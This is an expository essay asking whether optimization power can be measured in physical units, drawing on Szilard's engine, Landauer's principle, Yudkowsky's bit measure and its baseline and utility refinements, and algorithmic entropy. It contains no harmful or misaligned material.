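# Can optimization power be measured in physical units?

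## The question and the physics it needs

Optimization power is how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. The term comes from discussions of artificial intelligence, but it applies to anything that makes some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. Examples include a thermostat keeping a room at 20 °C, a chess player trying to checkmate an opponent, and a company trying to sell its product. The question is whether we can measure the optimization power of all three in one unit, as we measure both the heat from a stove and the work done by a crane in joules.

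Physics is a reasonable place to look for such a unit because it already relates one kind of control to energy. In *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, Leo Szilard (1929) calculated how much work someone can extract after learning which half of a box holds a single molecule. The amount depends only on the temperature. Later physicists extended this result to the thermodynamics of feedback control, in which a controller measures a system and acts on it. Their theory relates the information the controller gains to the entropy it can remove and the work it can extract.

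What the unit should count is less obvious. Take a thermostat with a 2-kilowatt heater. One could measure displacement, meaning how far the room's temperatures depart from those of the same room unheated. One could count the information in the sensor's readings, which is at most one bit per reading if the sensor distinguishes only "too cold" from "warm enough". One could add up the energy delivered, 2,000 joules for each second of heating, or record how often the room is at the temperature the occupant chose. These measures do not always change together. Doubling the heater's power doubles the joules per second but does not change the information per reading. Physics connects displacement, information and energy under certain conditions, which require a few definitions to state.

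### Entropy, information and free energy

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) illustrates entropy with two coins. One always lands heads, so you learn nothing from a toss and the entropy is zero. The other is fair and has the highest entropy a coin can have, which is one bit if the logarithm is to base 2. (A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.) With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

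Multiplying nats by Boltzmann's constant k_B, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, gives a number in the units of thermodynamic entropy, but the result is not always a thermodynamic entropy. Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, points out that the Shannon entropy of an isolated system (the formula above, applied to the exact positions and momenta of its particles) stays constant as the particles move, while thermodynamic entropy can rise. The two agree for a system in contact with heat baths in equilibrium if the observer knows only the baths' average energy and not their correlations with the system. A small particle in water at a steady temperature is a good candidate for this treatment. Assigning probabilities to the moves in a chess position also gives an entropy in bits, but converting that entropy to joules per kelvin does not give the thermodynamic entropy of the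 wooden pieces.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose a switch is up or down with equal probability and a sensor reports its position wrongly one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit, afterwards it is 0.47 bits, and so the report carries 0.53 bits. A perfect sensor would supply the whole bit. A sensor that is wrong half the time supplies nothing, because its reports are then independent of the switch.

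Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, expresses how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits with a fair coin as the reference. Swapping the two coins gives 0.74 bits, so the choice of reference changes the number. The figure of 0.53 also appeared earlier because mutual information is the relative entropy of the observer's probabilities after a reading, with those before it as the reference, averaged over the possible readings. Goerlich, Hoek and colleagues (2025) write the information gained by a measurement in this form in *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines*.

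Free energy brings in joules. It is the most work that can be drawn from a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T, counted from a common zero, and its formula is F = U − TS, with U the average energy and S the entropy in thermodynamic units. Parrondo's example is a memory made from a particle in one of two equally deep wells, with a barrier between them too high for the particle to cross by chance. The particle's average energy is the same whichever well it occupies. If it is certainly in the left well, the entropy of the memory is zero; if it is equally likely to be in either, the entropy is k_B ln 2. The memory in a known state therefore has k_BT ln 2 more free energy than the memory in a random one, and a slow enough process can extract that difference as work by letting the memory become random. (Going the other way, from random to known, costs at least as much,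 which is Landauer's principle.)

De Oliveira Junior and colleagues derive the general rule that a system's free energy exceeds its equilibrium value by k_BT times the relative entropy, in nats, between its actual distribution and the equilibrium one. For a memory that is in the left well with probability 0.9, the excess is 0.37 k_BT. So a departure from a baseline can be measured in joules, at least where the baseline is thermal equilibrium.

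### Acting with and without a measurement

Engineers call control open-loop if the controller acts without measuring the system's current state, like a heater on a timer, and closed-loop if its action depends on a measurement, like a heater on a thermostat. Touchette and Lloyd define this distinction formally in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Let X be the initial state of the system and C the state of the controller, which fixes the action. Control is open-loop if the mutual information I(X;C) = 0 and closed-loop otherwise.

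Their example has a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. The system starts in either state with equal probability, so its entropy is one bit. Without a measurement, the controller can leave the state alone, flip it, or choose between the two at random, but the entropy stays at one bit in every case. With a perfect sensor, the controller gathers one bit of information about the state, which lets it leave a 0 alone and flip a 1. The system then always ends at 0, so its entropy falls by one bit, to zero.

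The match depends on which actions are available. If the controller has a third action, "set to 0 whatever the state", it can remove the same bit of entropy without measuring the state. Touchette and Lloyd call actions of this kind, which map several states onto fewer, dissipative. A brake, for example, brings a car to rest from any speed, so nobody needs to read the speedometer first. The amount of entropy removed from a system therefore doesn't, on its own, show how much information the controller used.

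### Maxwell's demon and the Szilard engine

The physics of closed-loop control began with a thought experiment about the second law of thermodynamics. By this law, no cyclic process can turn heat from a single source into work without some other effect. In an 1867 letter, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a vessel of hot gas and a vessel of cold gas, joined by a small hole, and a being who could see single molecules and slide a shutter across the hole. The being lets unusually slow molecules out of the hot gas and unusually fast ones out of the cold gas, so the hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder without anyone doing work. Maxwell wrote that "only the intelligence of a very observant and neat-fingered being has been employed". Lord Kelvin later named the being a demon. A simpler demon needs to know only which way a molecule is heading. It lets molecules through in one direction, so pressure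 builds up on one side, and the pressure difference can drive an engine.

Replacing the demon with a mechanism does not work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* recounts, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a spring-loaded trapdoor light enough for molecules to push open. Collisions heat the spring until the door flaps at random and lets molecules through both ways. But Smoluchowski left open the possibility that such a device could run reliably if intelligent beings operated it. Szilard took up this case, using a gas of one molecule so that he could calculate every quantity.

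The engine is a box of volume V that contains the molecule and touches a heat bath at temperature T. The molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box. The demon slides a partition into the middle, leaving the molecule in the left or right half with probability ½ each. The demon then measures which half the molecule is in. This gives it one bit of information and puts its probabilities for the molecule's position one bit of relative entropy away from equilibrium.

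Next the demon attaches a weight to the partition in such a way that the weight rises as the molecule pushes the partition into the empty half. This is where the bit is needed, since with the weight attached for the wrong side the partition would have to move against the pressure, and the demon would have to supply work instead of gaining it. The partition moves slowly, and the bath keeps the molecule at temperature T throughout. A gas of one molecule in a volume V′ exerts an average pressure of k_BT/V′, so the work done in expanding from V/2 to V is

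W = ∫ (k_BT/V′) dV′ = k_BT ln 2.

Finally, the demon removes the partition, and the molecule has the whole box again. The weight is higher than before, and the energy that lifted it came from the bath as heat. Apart from the weight and the bath, the only thing that has changed is the demon's record of "left" or "right".

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, k_BT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and k_BT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a little under half of the molecule's average kinetic energy. Raising a one-gram weight by one centimetre takes about 10⁻⁴ joules, which would require about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ perfect cycles.

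Szilard also allowed the partition to go in off-centre, which gives a check that the work extracted depends on the information gained. If the partition is a quarter of the way along, the molecule is in the small part one time in four, and its fourfold expansion yields k_BT ln 4 of work. The other three times it is in the large part, and the expansion yields only k_BT ln (4/3). The average work is 0.56 k_BT, which equals k_BT times the entropy of the measurement result in nats (0.56 nats, or 0.81 bits).

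Physicists have questioned the idealizations. A single molecule hits the partition only now and then, so k_BT ln 2 has to be read as an average over many cycles or many linked engines. Inserting the partition takes no work in classical physics, but it does for a quantum particle, whose energy levels shift when the space available to it shrinks. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues analyze the quantum version, where the work is divided differently among the steps but the total for one molecule is still k_BT ln 2.

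Szilard argued that the second law holds because measurement itself must produce entropy, on average at least k ln 2 in the symmetric case. Later work attributed this entropy, at least in part, to resetting the demon's memory. Szilard's account of what the intelligent being contributes has lasted better. The being sets a lever according to where the molecule is, and the lever stays in place when the molecule moves on. The being thus supplies a correlation between two coordinates and a memory, and a nonliving device can supply both. Still's *To Work is to Think* notes that Szilard's paper was recognized late and now counts as the founding paper on information engines, devices that measure thermal fluctuations and use feedback to turn them into work or stored energy.

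### Five tests for a unit of steering

In the ideal Szilard engine with a central partition, the bit learned, the one-bit departure from equilibrium and the k_BT ln 2 of work all match, and the weight always rises, as the demon wanted. For a thermostat, a chess player or a company, these quantities need not match and the goal need not be achieved. A measure that covers both these systems and the Szilard engine has to meet five requirements.

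1. It needs a fixed unit. A bit is the same size for a coin and for a molecule. The joules that correspond to a bit are not fixed until someone states a temperature: 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ at 300 K, a hundredth of that at 3 K.

2. There has to be a procedure for measuring it, one that two people could carry out on the same system and get the same number. For a molecule in a box the probabilities follow from the volumes. For a company, someone would have to say which observations yield the probabilities.

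3. It needs a stated baseline. Imagine a chess player who always beats a certain opponent. If a player making random moves would win one game in a thousand, the expert has made a win a thousand times likelier. If the comparison is with a club player who wins half the time, the factor is two.

4. It should be sensitive to which outcome is wanted. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues list it among the defining properties of information that it is "label-independent": only the probability of an event counts, not what the event is. Confining the molecule to the left half of the box lowers its entropy by exactly as much as confining it to the right half, and this is so whichever half the demon was aiming for.

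5. It should allow comparison between unlike systems, so that equal numbers mean equal amounts of steering. One bit from a thermostat's sensor would be worth at most 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules in a Szilard engine at 300 K. The same bit can switch on a heater that delivers 2,000 joules in the next second, all of it from the electricity supply.

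## Optimization power in bits

Entropy fails the fourth of these requirements because it doesn't take into account which outcome anyone wants. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed a measure, in bits, based on the system's preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

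The recipe of Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is to count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

Suppose a system achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight, the best and the second best, are at least as good as the one achieved, so the system scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score zero, since all eight are at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so a system with 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky put it in an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008).

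Because the measure is logarithmic, scores for unrelated tasks can be added. If a system achieves an outcome in the top quarter for one task and the top eighth for another, random choices would do as well at both one time in 32. The combined score is 5 bits, with 2 from the first task and 3 from the second.

Yudkowsky's example of an optimized object is a Toyota Corolla. It contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them make a car. The Corolla is not optimal, since better cars are possible, but its designers still had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Nobody can count the arrangements that are at least as good as a Corolla. Yudkowsky accepts that people won't be able to calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems, and treats the exact value as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

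The figure resembles an entropy, and Yudkowsky calls it the negentropy (negative entropy) of a system relative to a preference ordering. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows its setting. Forcing it to "survives" removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law at least one bit must appear elsewhere, perhaps in a photon that flies off into space. Total physical entropy hasn't fallen, but people care about the switch and not the photon, so the world is one bit better by their ranking. Forcing the switch to "destroyed" would remove the same amount of physical entropy from it but score zero.

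However, anyone who can choose the ranking after the fact can give any outcome the top score. For example, any sequence of 30 coin flips would count as 30 bits of optimization power if we assumed afterward that some mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is to assume a system has a goal only if this helps predict its behavior enough to shorten the total description, which includes the goal and the system's power. There is no need to assume a goal for a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is just as short a description.

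### From counting to a baseline

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely when the optimizer is absent. This is rarely so. An unheated room in winter is much more likely to be at 5 °C than at 20 °C. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several definitions, therefore uses a baseline distribution p, the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer does not act or takes some default action:

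OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(x′), summing over all outcomes x′ at least as good as x.

Two bits now mean that the baseline would do this well a quarter of the time. Counting is the special case in which p is the same for every outcome. The chess expert's win is worth about 10 bits if the baseline is the random mover and 1 bit if it is the club player.

Most actions have uncertain results. If action a leads to outcome x with probability p_a(x), its optimization power is the expected value

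OP(a) = Σ p_a(x) OP(x).

An action that yields the best of eight equally likely outcomes half the time, and the worst the other half, scores 1.5 bits on average. An action that doesn't change the probabilities of the eight outcomes still has an expected score of 1.09 bits, because chance alone sometimes produces a good result. A measured average therefore has to be compared with 1.09 bits here, and with another figure if the baseline is different.

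### Attempts to use utilities

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so a measure based only on ranking can put actions in the wrong order. Suppose a gambler can win nothing, £30 or £40, each with baseline probability one third. One action guarantees £30, which scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of £40 or nothing, which scores 0.79 bits. The second action has the higher optimization power, but a gambler who wants the highest average winnings should take the first, because it averages £30 and the second averages £20.

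The obvious remedy is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of such a function. The theorem doesn't fix the function's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the agent's choices unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather unchanged. A measure of optimization power shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent functions is used.

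Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, found a way to express utilities in bits. It relies on a fact about codes: messages are shortest on average if common symbols have short codes, which is why Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a distribution q spends −log₂ q(x) bits on outcome x. If the outcomes actually follow another distribution, p_a, the average length is the cross-entropy,

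H(p_a, q) = −Σ p_a(x) log₂ q(x).

Any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes defines a probability distribution q(x) = 2^u(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes. In the code based on q, the code length of x is log₂ Z − u(x), so the average code length, or cross-entropy, is log₂ Z minus the expected utility. Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the lowest cross-entropy. If builders want a house, q gives a high probability to states in which the house stands, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the world's description in that code.

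Cross-entropy is also the sum H(p_a) + D(p_a‖q), where the first term is the entropy of the results and the second is their relative entropy with respect to q. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore makes the world more predictable, more like a particular model, or both.

All these quantities are in bits, but the bits have no fixed size. Wentworth points out that one can multiply u by any positive number before building q, which gives a whole family of models for the same agent. With three outcomes, doubling the utilities has this effect:

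| Outcome | Utility | Code length (bits) | Utility, doubled | Code length (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Middle | 1 | 1.81 | 2 | 2.39 |
| Best | 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.39 |

Moving the world from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits on the first scale and 4 on the second, although the agent and the outcomes are the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that the extra "bits" of one action over another are just the extra units of expected utility.

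Physics has a formula of the same form that avoids this problem. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/k_BT), and T can be measured with a thermometer. A commenter on the 2023 post suggested that behaviour might provide the equivalent of T for utilities, if real systems choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Another commenter asked where the scale would come from, and the discussion did not settle the question.

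*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) faces the same scale problem. It represents an agent's "optimizing power" by a number k. At k = 0 the baseline probabilities are unchanged, and as k grows, probability moves towards the states that the agent values most. In one version, the new probability of a state x is proportional to p(x)e^(k g(x)), where p(x) is its baseline probability and g(x) is its value to the agent. For two equally likely states with values 0 and 1, setting k = 1 gives the better state a probability of 0.73. If the values are instead written as 0 and 2, k = ½ gives the same probability. For finite worlds, the paper fixes the scale by stipulating a value of 0 for the worst imaginable state and 1 for the best.

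Cross and colleagues also allow an optimizer that puts all the probability on the best state as soon as k exceeds zero. For that optimizer, k = 0.001 and k = 1,000 give identical results. This does not affect their proofs, which concern what happens to human values as k grows without limit. But it means that k is a setting in a model, and in general k cannot be inferred from what a system achieved.

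### Measuring from the worst outcome

One way to get rid of the arbitrary zero and unit is to measure every utility from that of the worst outcome, w. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries the formula

OP(x) = −log₂ [Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u(w)) / Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u(w))],

where the upper sum covers the outcomes at least as good as x and the lower sum covers all of them. In words, it asks what share of the baseline's expected utility, over and above the worst case, comes from outcomes this good. Doubling the utilities doubles both sums, and adding a constant changes neither.

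The problem is that the score depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2 and equal baseline probabilities, the best one supplies two thirds of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Suppose the list also includes a catastrophe with utility −1,000 and probability zero. Measured from there, the three original outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, so the best supplies almost exactly a third of the total and its score rises to 1.58 bits.

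The 2023 post rejects the formula for this reason, but wrongly claims that an imaginary catastrophe can push the score as low as one likes. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's measure, which would give log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the formula loses the sensitivity to utilities that it was meant to add. Measuring from the baseline's average utility instead makes the lower sum zero, and the formula breaks down.

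Other measures suggested in the discussion of the post do not use bits. One counts how many standard deviations the expected utility lies above the baseline average. Another divides the improvement over that average by the largest possible improvement. For eight equally likely outcomes with utilities 0 to 7, the second best scores 1.09 standard deviations on the first measure and 71 per cent on the second. Rescaling the utilities changes neither figure.

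Any similar measure will probably be expected utility in another unit. Suppose a score must be zero when expected utility stays at its baseline value, rise whenever expected utility rises, stay the same when the utility function is rescaled, and average over uncertain results as OP(a) does. Because this score ranks gambles by expected utility and averages over results, it is itself a utility function for the same agent, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The baseline fixes its zero, so only the unit, such as the standard deviation, is left to choose.

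Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, has suggested dropping the averaging and defining the optimization power of an action as the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have given an expected utility at least as high. Relative entropy can measure the disturbance, with the baseline as the reference distribution. Guaranteeing the best of the eight outcomes still scores 3 bits. Guaranteeing the second best scores only about 1 bit, because a mixture of outcomes with the same average utility departs less from the baseline than a guaranteed outcome does. If the best outcome were worth 70 instead of 7, guaranteeing the second best would score zero, since the baseline's average utility would already be higher. These bits do not depend on the scale of the utilities, and they can be converted into free energy when the baseline is thermal equilibrium. The measure still requires a baseline.

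Researchers have since moved towards a related question, how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines this with respect to a known utility function or a class of candidate functions, adapting a method for inferring goals from behaviour.

### Objections to the measure

A commenter on the 2023 post imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best world you can think of, and the other gives you a taco. If the best world had a baseline probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, pressing the first button would count as 100 bits of optimization, while pressing the second might count as 3.

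Yudkowsky did not intend the number of bits to measure difficulty. To measure intelligence, he would divide optimization power by the resources used. Without a correction like this, trying every option in turn would score as well as any cleverer method. A different baseline also removes much of the gap between the buttons. If the alternative is a person who presses one of the two at random, the first button is worth 1 bit and the taco zero. The other 99 bits are better credited to whoever built the machine behind the first button.

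The size of the outcome space can cause a similar distortion. Imagine a program designed to print the smallest whole number it can, which prints 0. If every number counts equally, this result scores about 33 bits when the printer is limited to ten digits and about 66 bits when the limit is twenty, even though the program does the same thing in both cases.

Other critics argue that the measure depends on ignorance. Someone who understands an optimizer perfectly is never surprised by what it achieves, so learning more about a machine would seem to make it less of an optimizer. The reply is that the measure should use the surprise an observer would feel at the outcome if they assumed no optimizer was present. The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a room-tidying robot. If the room would be tidy without the robot with probability 1/2,048, a tidy room counts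 as 11 bits, however well the observer knows the robot. Learning more about the room can even raise the score, if it shows that the room was more likely to stay messy without the robot.

This reply also suggests measuring the baseline by setting up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and recording what happens. That would largely meet the requirement that two people get the same number, but it works only for small scores. If a thousand rooms without the robot all stay untidy, the experimenter can be fairly confident that the robot's score is above 8 bits, but can't tell 11 from 30. Each additional bit takes twice as many trials. The method can't be used on a company or a government, because there is no second copy to run.

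A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. Yudkowsky says that highly optimized events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied with a case in which any optimizer, if present, would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the baseline would do that well only one time in 1,024. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the result is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one, and the measure gives only the second probability.

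The most serious objection is that choosing the baseline may be most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good baseline would reflect this. But constructing one requires working out what makes some outcomes harder to reach than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to quantify. It is also unclear how much to remove along with the optimizer. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport. The baseline might be the car turning at random at each junction, which removes the friend's goal of reaching the airport but keeps the car, the roads and the friend's ability to drive. So you have to know where the optimizer is, and what it consists of, before you can measure its power.

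People also tend to set the baseline at their own level. Yudkowsky notes that they give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because they already consider it probable. He thinks people say AI has made no progress partly because they compare the machine with a person instead of with a random process, which would be the baseline for its optimization power.

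Dependence on a baseline isn't necessarily a flaw. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), which defines value relative to a goal, points out that information is relative to a prior and energy to a frame of reference, yet both are fundamental quantities. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects relative quantities as such, but the baseline for optimization power is harder to specify in practice. Two physicists who disagree about a train's kinetic energy can settle the matter by stating how fast each of them is moving, whereas people who disagree about a company's optimization power would have to state a probability for everything that might have happened without the company.

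### Algorithmic entropy as a baseline

A more ambitious response is to look for a baseline that doesn't depend on any observer. The main candidate is algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) print a description of a state. A string of a million zeros has low algorithmic entropy because a short program, "print 0 a million times", can produce it, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has high algorithmic entropy because no program much shorter than the list itself can print it.

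Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, build a version of thermodynamics on this idea. They divide the possible positions and momenta of the particles into small cells, so that a state can have a finite description. The algorithmic entropy of a cell x is

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and π(x) is the volume of the cell. If all cells have the same volume, only K(x) matters. A gas with every particle in one place has a low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can repeat the same coordinates. Shannon's entropy, by comparison, has no value for a single state until someone supplies a probability distribution.

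The memory of Maxwell's demon best illustrates the attraction for a theory of optimization. Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, argues that how much more the demon can do depends on the space left in its memory, which can't depend on what a bystander believes about the contents. If the demon's record of the molecules has a pattern, the demon can compress it to free some space. If the record has no pattern, the demon can make room only by destroying information. In both cases, compressibility is a property of the memory. If a bystander learns what the record contains, the bystander's brain becomes physically correlated with the memory, and someone could use that correlation to help clear the memory.

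Algorithmic entropy can also express how far a state is from thermal equilibrium. For a memory of 1,000 binary digits whose states are all equally likely at equilibrium, the distance is 1,000 − K(x) bits. If the shortest program for "all zeros" is 50 bits long, that state is 950 bits from equilibrium. At equilibrium, the chance of finding the memory in a state at least that far away is at most about 2⁻⁹⁵⁰. This distance looks a lot like Yudkowsky's measure, with equilibrium as the baseline and simplicity as the preference ordering.

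It still requires choosing a prior. Ebtekar and Hutter note that their formula is the ordinary entropy of a state with 2^(−K(x)) in place of its probability, so the universal computer supplies the distribution instead of the observer. *Algorithmic information and simplicity in statistical physics* shows how much can depend on the choice of computer, since one can define a universal computer that has no short programs and for which nothing is simple.

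The choice of computer hardly matters for thermodynamics. Switching computers changes the entropy assigned to a state by at most the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other. Ebtekar and Hutter take a deliberately pessimistic length of 12 gibibytes, about 100 billion bits, and find that it corresponds to less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. By comparison, melting a gram of ice changes its entropy by about 1.2 joules per kelvin. But the choice could matter for optimization power, where a chess win might measure 10 bits and a tidy room 11. Even a one-kilobyte translation program, about 8,000 bits, could shift those values by hundreds of times their size.

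In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to remove the dependence by averaging over all universal computers. Unnatural computers would get less weight, on the grounds that they are hard for other computers to imitate. The weights would come from letting computers imitate one another at random until the proportions settled, but Müller proved that the proportions never settle over the set of all computers.

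K(x) is also uncomputable in general. Running all the short programs and noting the shortest one so far that has printed x gives an upper limit that falls towards the true value. You can never be sure that the limit has reached the true value, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. For a typical state of many particles, physicists can estimate K from the Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the number of microscopic states that look the same on a large scale. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) concludes that in practice one has to rely on such conventional definitions. Someone then has to decide what "look the same" means, so the measure again depends on an observer.

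Even with an agreed computer and unlimited time, algorithmic entropy would not provide a preference ordering. It ranks states by simplicity, and what people want is often not simple. A novel takes a much longer program to print than the same number of pages filled with the letter "a". A chessboard with White checkmated is about as easy to describe as one with Black checkmated.

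## What a bit of steering costs in joules

One baseline from physics is thermal equilibrium, the distribution a system settles into if nobody disturbs it and its surroundings stay at a fixed temperature. Using it doesn't require choosing a computer or guessing what might have happened. Relative to this baseline, a bit of optimization power requires an exact minimum number of joules.

### From bits to joules

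Let π(x) be the equilibrium probability of outcome x, and let the target A contain every outcome at least as good as some threshold. If the probabilities in A add up to q, a controller that guarantees an outcome in A has an optimization power of at least log₂(1/q) bits. The controller must replace π with a distribution p that assigns zero probability outside A. A system with distribution p has a free energy k_BT × D(p‖π) above its equilibrium value, where D(p‖π) is the relative entropy. Of the many distributions that qualify, the one with the smallest relative entropy therefore requires the least free energy.

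Inside A, π(x) equals q π_A(x), where π_A is the equilibrium distribution of a system that cannot leave A. So

D(p‖π) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / (q π_A(x))] = ln(1/q) + D(p‖π_A).

The last term is zero if p is the same as π_A and positive otherwise. The cheapest controller therefore keeps the system in the target and leaves everything within the target to chance. Its cost in free energy is

k_BT ln(1/q) = k_BT ln 2 × (optimization power in bits).

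At 300 K this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Twenty bits, enough to hit a target of about one in a million, require 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A single photon of green light carries about seven times as much energy.

*Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium* (Esposito and Van den Broeck, 2011) proves that taking a system from equilibrium to p requires at least this much work if the forces on the system are the same at the end as at the start. In theory, one can reach the minimum by slowly changing the forces until p is the new equilibrium, then restoring the original forces so suddenly that the system has no time to respond. This might in general require control over infinitely many features of the system, so it is a proof of principle rather than a practical method.

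Suppose a piston slowly compresses a gas of N particles into the left half of a box, doing N k_BT ln 2 of work. At equilibrium in the open box, the chance of finding all the particles in that half is 2^(−N), so the score is N bits. If the piston is then pulled out instantly, the gas is still in the left half for a moment, and its free energy is N k_BT ln 2 above equilibrium. Putting the piston back at once and letting the gas push it slowly outward recovers all of that energy as work. If the gas spreads out freely instead, the free energy is lost.

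The price is lower if the controller may sometimes miss. For a controller that hits the target with probability r, the same reasoning gives a minimum of

k_BT [r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))].

Hitting the one-in-a-million target nine times in ten takes 12.2 k_BT of energy, while hitting it every time takes 13.9 k_BT. When q = ½, the formula is the same one de Oliveira Junior and colleagues give for resetting a memory with success rate r.

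### Weights, chess moves and wells

The conversion gives the right answer for a one-gram weight on a table. At equilibrium, the chance that the weight is at least a height h above the table is e^(−mgh/k_BT), where m is its mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The minimum work needed to hold it there is therefore mgh, which is the ordinary work of lifting it. Lifting it one centimetre takes about 10⁻⁴ joules.

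The score, however, is about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits. Anyone who picks up a paper clip achieves this, and so does a gust of wind that blows one onto a book. A mole of gas compressed into half of its box scores 6 × 10²³ bits, and the compression takes about 1,700 joules of work. These scores are correct relative to thermal equilibrium, but they mostly reflect the fact that everyday objects involve energies far larger than k_BT.

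A brilliant chess move shows the opposite problem: its bits can't be converted to joules, because random legal moves are not a thermal distribution and there is no temperature to put in the formula. If a player finds the best of 32 legal moves, the choice is worth 5 bits relative to a random legal move, and multiplying by k_BT ln 2 at room temperature gives 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Nothing in the game uses that amount of energy. Lifting a 30-gram piece by 5 centimetres takes about 0.015 joules whether the move is brilliant or a blunder, and the piece ends at the same height as it started. Since the board is level, thermal equilibrium favours no square over any other, so relative to equilibrium, putting the piece on a particular square is worth 6 bits (one square in 64) wherever it lands.

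Even when the baseline is thermal, the minimum energy needed to steer a system doesn't depend on which outcome is the goal. Forcing a particle into either of two equal wells takes at least k_BT ln 2, but scores one bit if the well is the intended one and zero if it isn't. Free energy therefore sets an upper limit on optimization power relative to equilibrium. One joule at 300 K can produce at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and a poor controller may produce none.

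The ceiling also disappears if the baseline is what would have happened without the controller and the system starts far from equilibrium. Suppose a one-kilogram vase on a shelf 1.5 metres high has one chance in a million of falling in the next hour. Someone who wants it on the floor can nudge it over the edge, which scores 20 bits and releases about 15 joules. The full inequality of Esposito and Van den Broeck allows for this. It subtracts the relative entropy of the starting state from that of the final state, so free energy already stored in the system can supply the energy needed. *Experimental nonequilibrium memory erasure beyond Landauer's bound* (Ciampini, Wenzl and colleagues, 2021) makes the same adjustment to the energy needed to reset a memory that starts out of equilibrium. Most things that people steer are more like the vase than the particle, since food, fuel, batteries and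 tall buildings are far from equilibrium before anyone touches them.

### Landauer's principle

The calculation so far covers only the steered system. A controller that measures must also record the result, and if it works in cycles, it must eventually clear that record. Resetting a two-well memory to "left" from an unknown state is the conversion above with q = ½, so it takes at least k_BT ln 2 of work, the minimum set by Landauer's principle.

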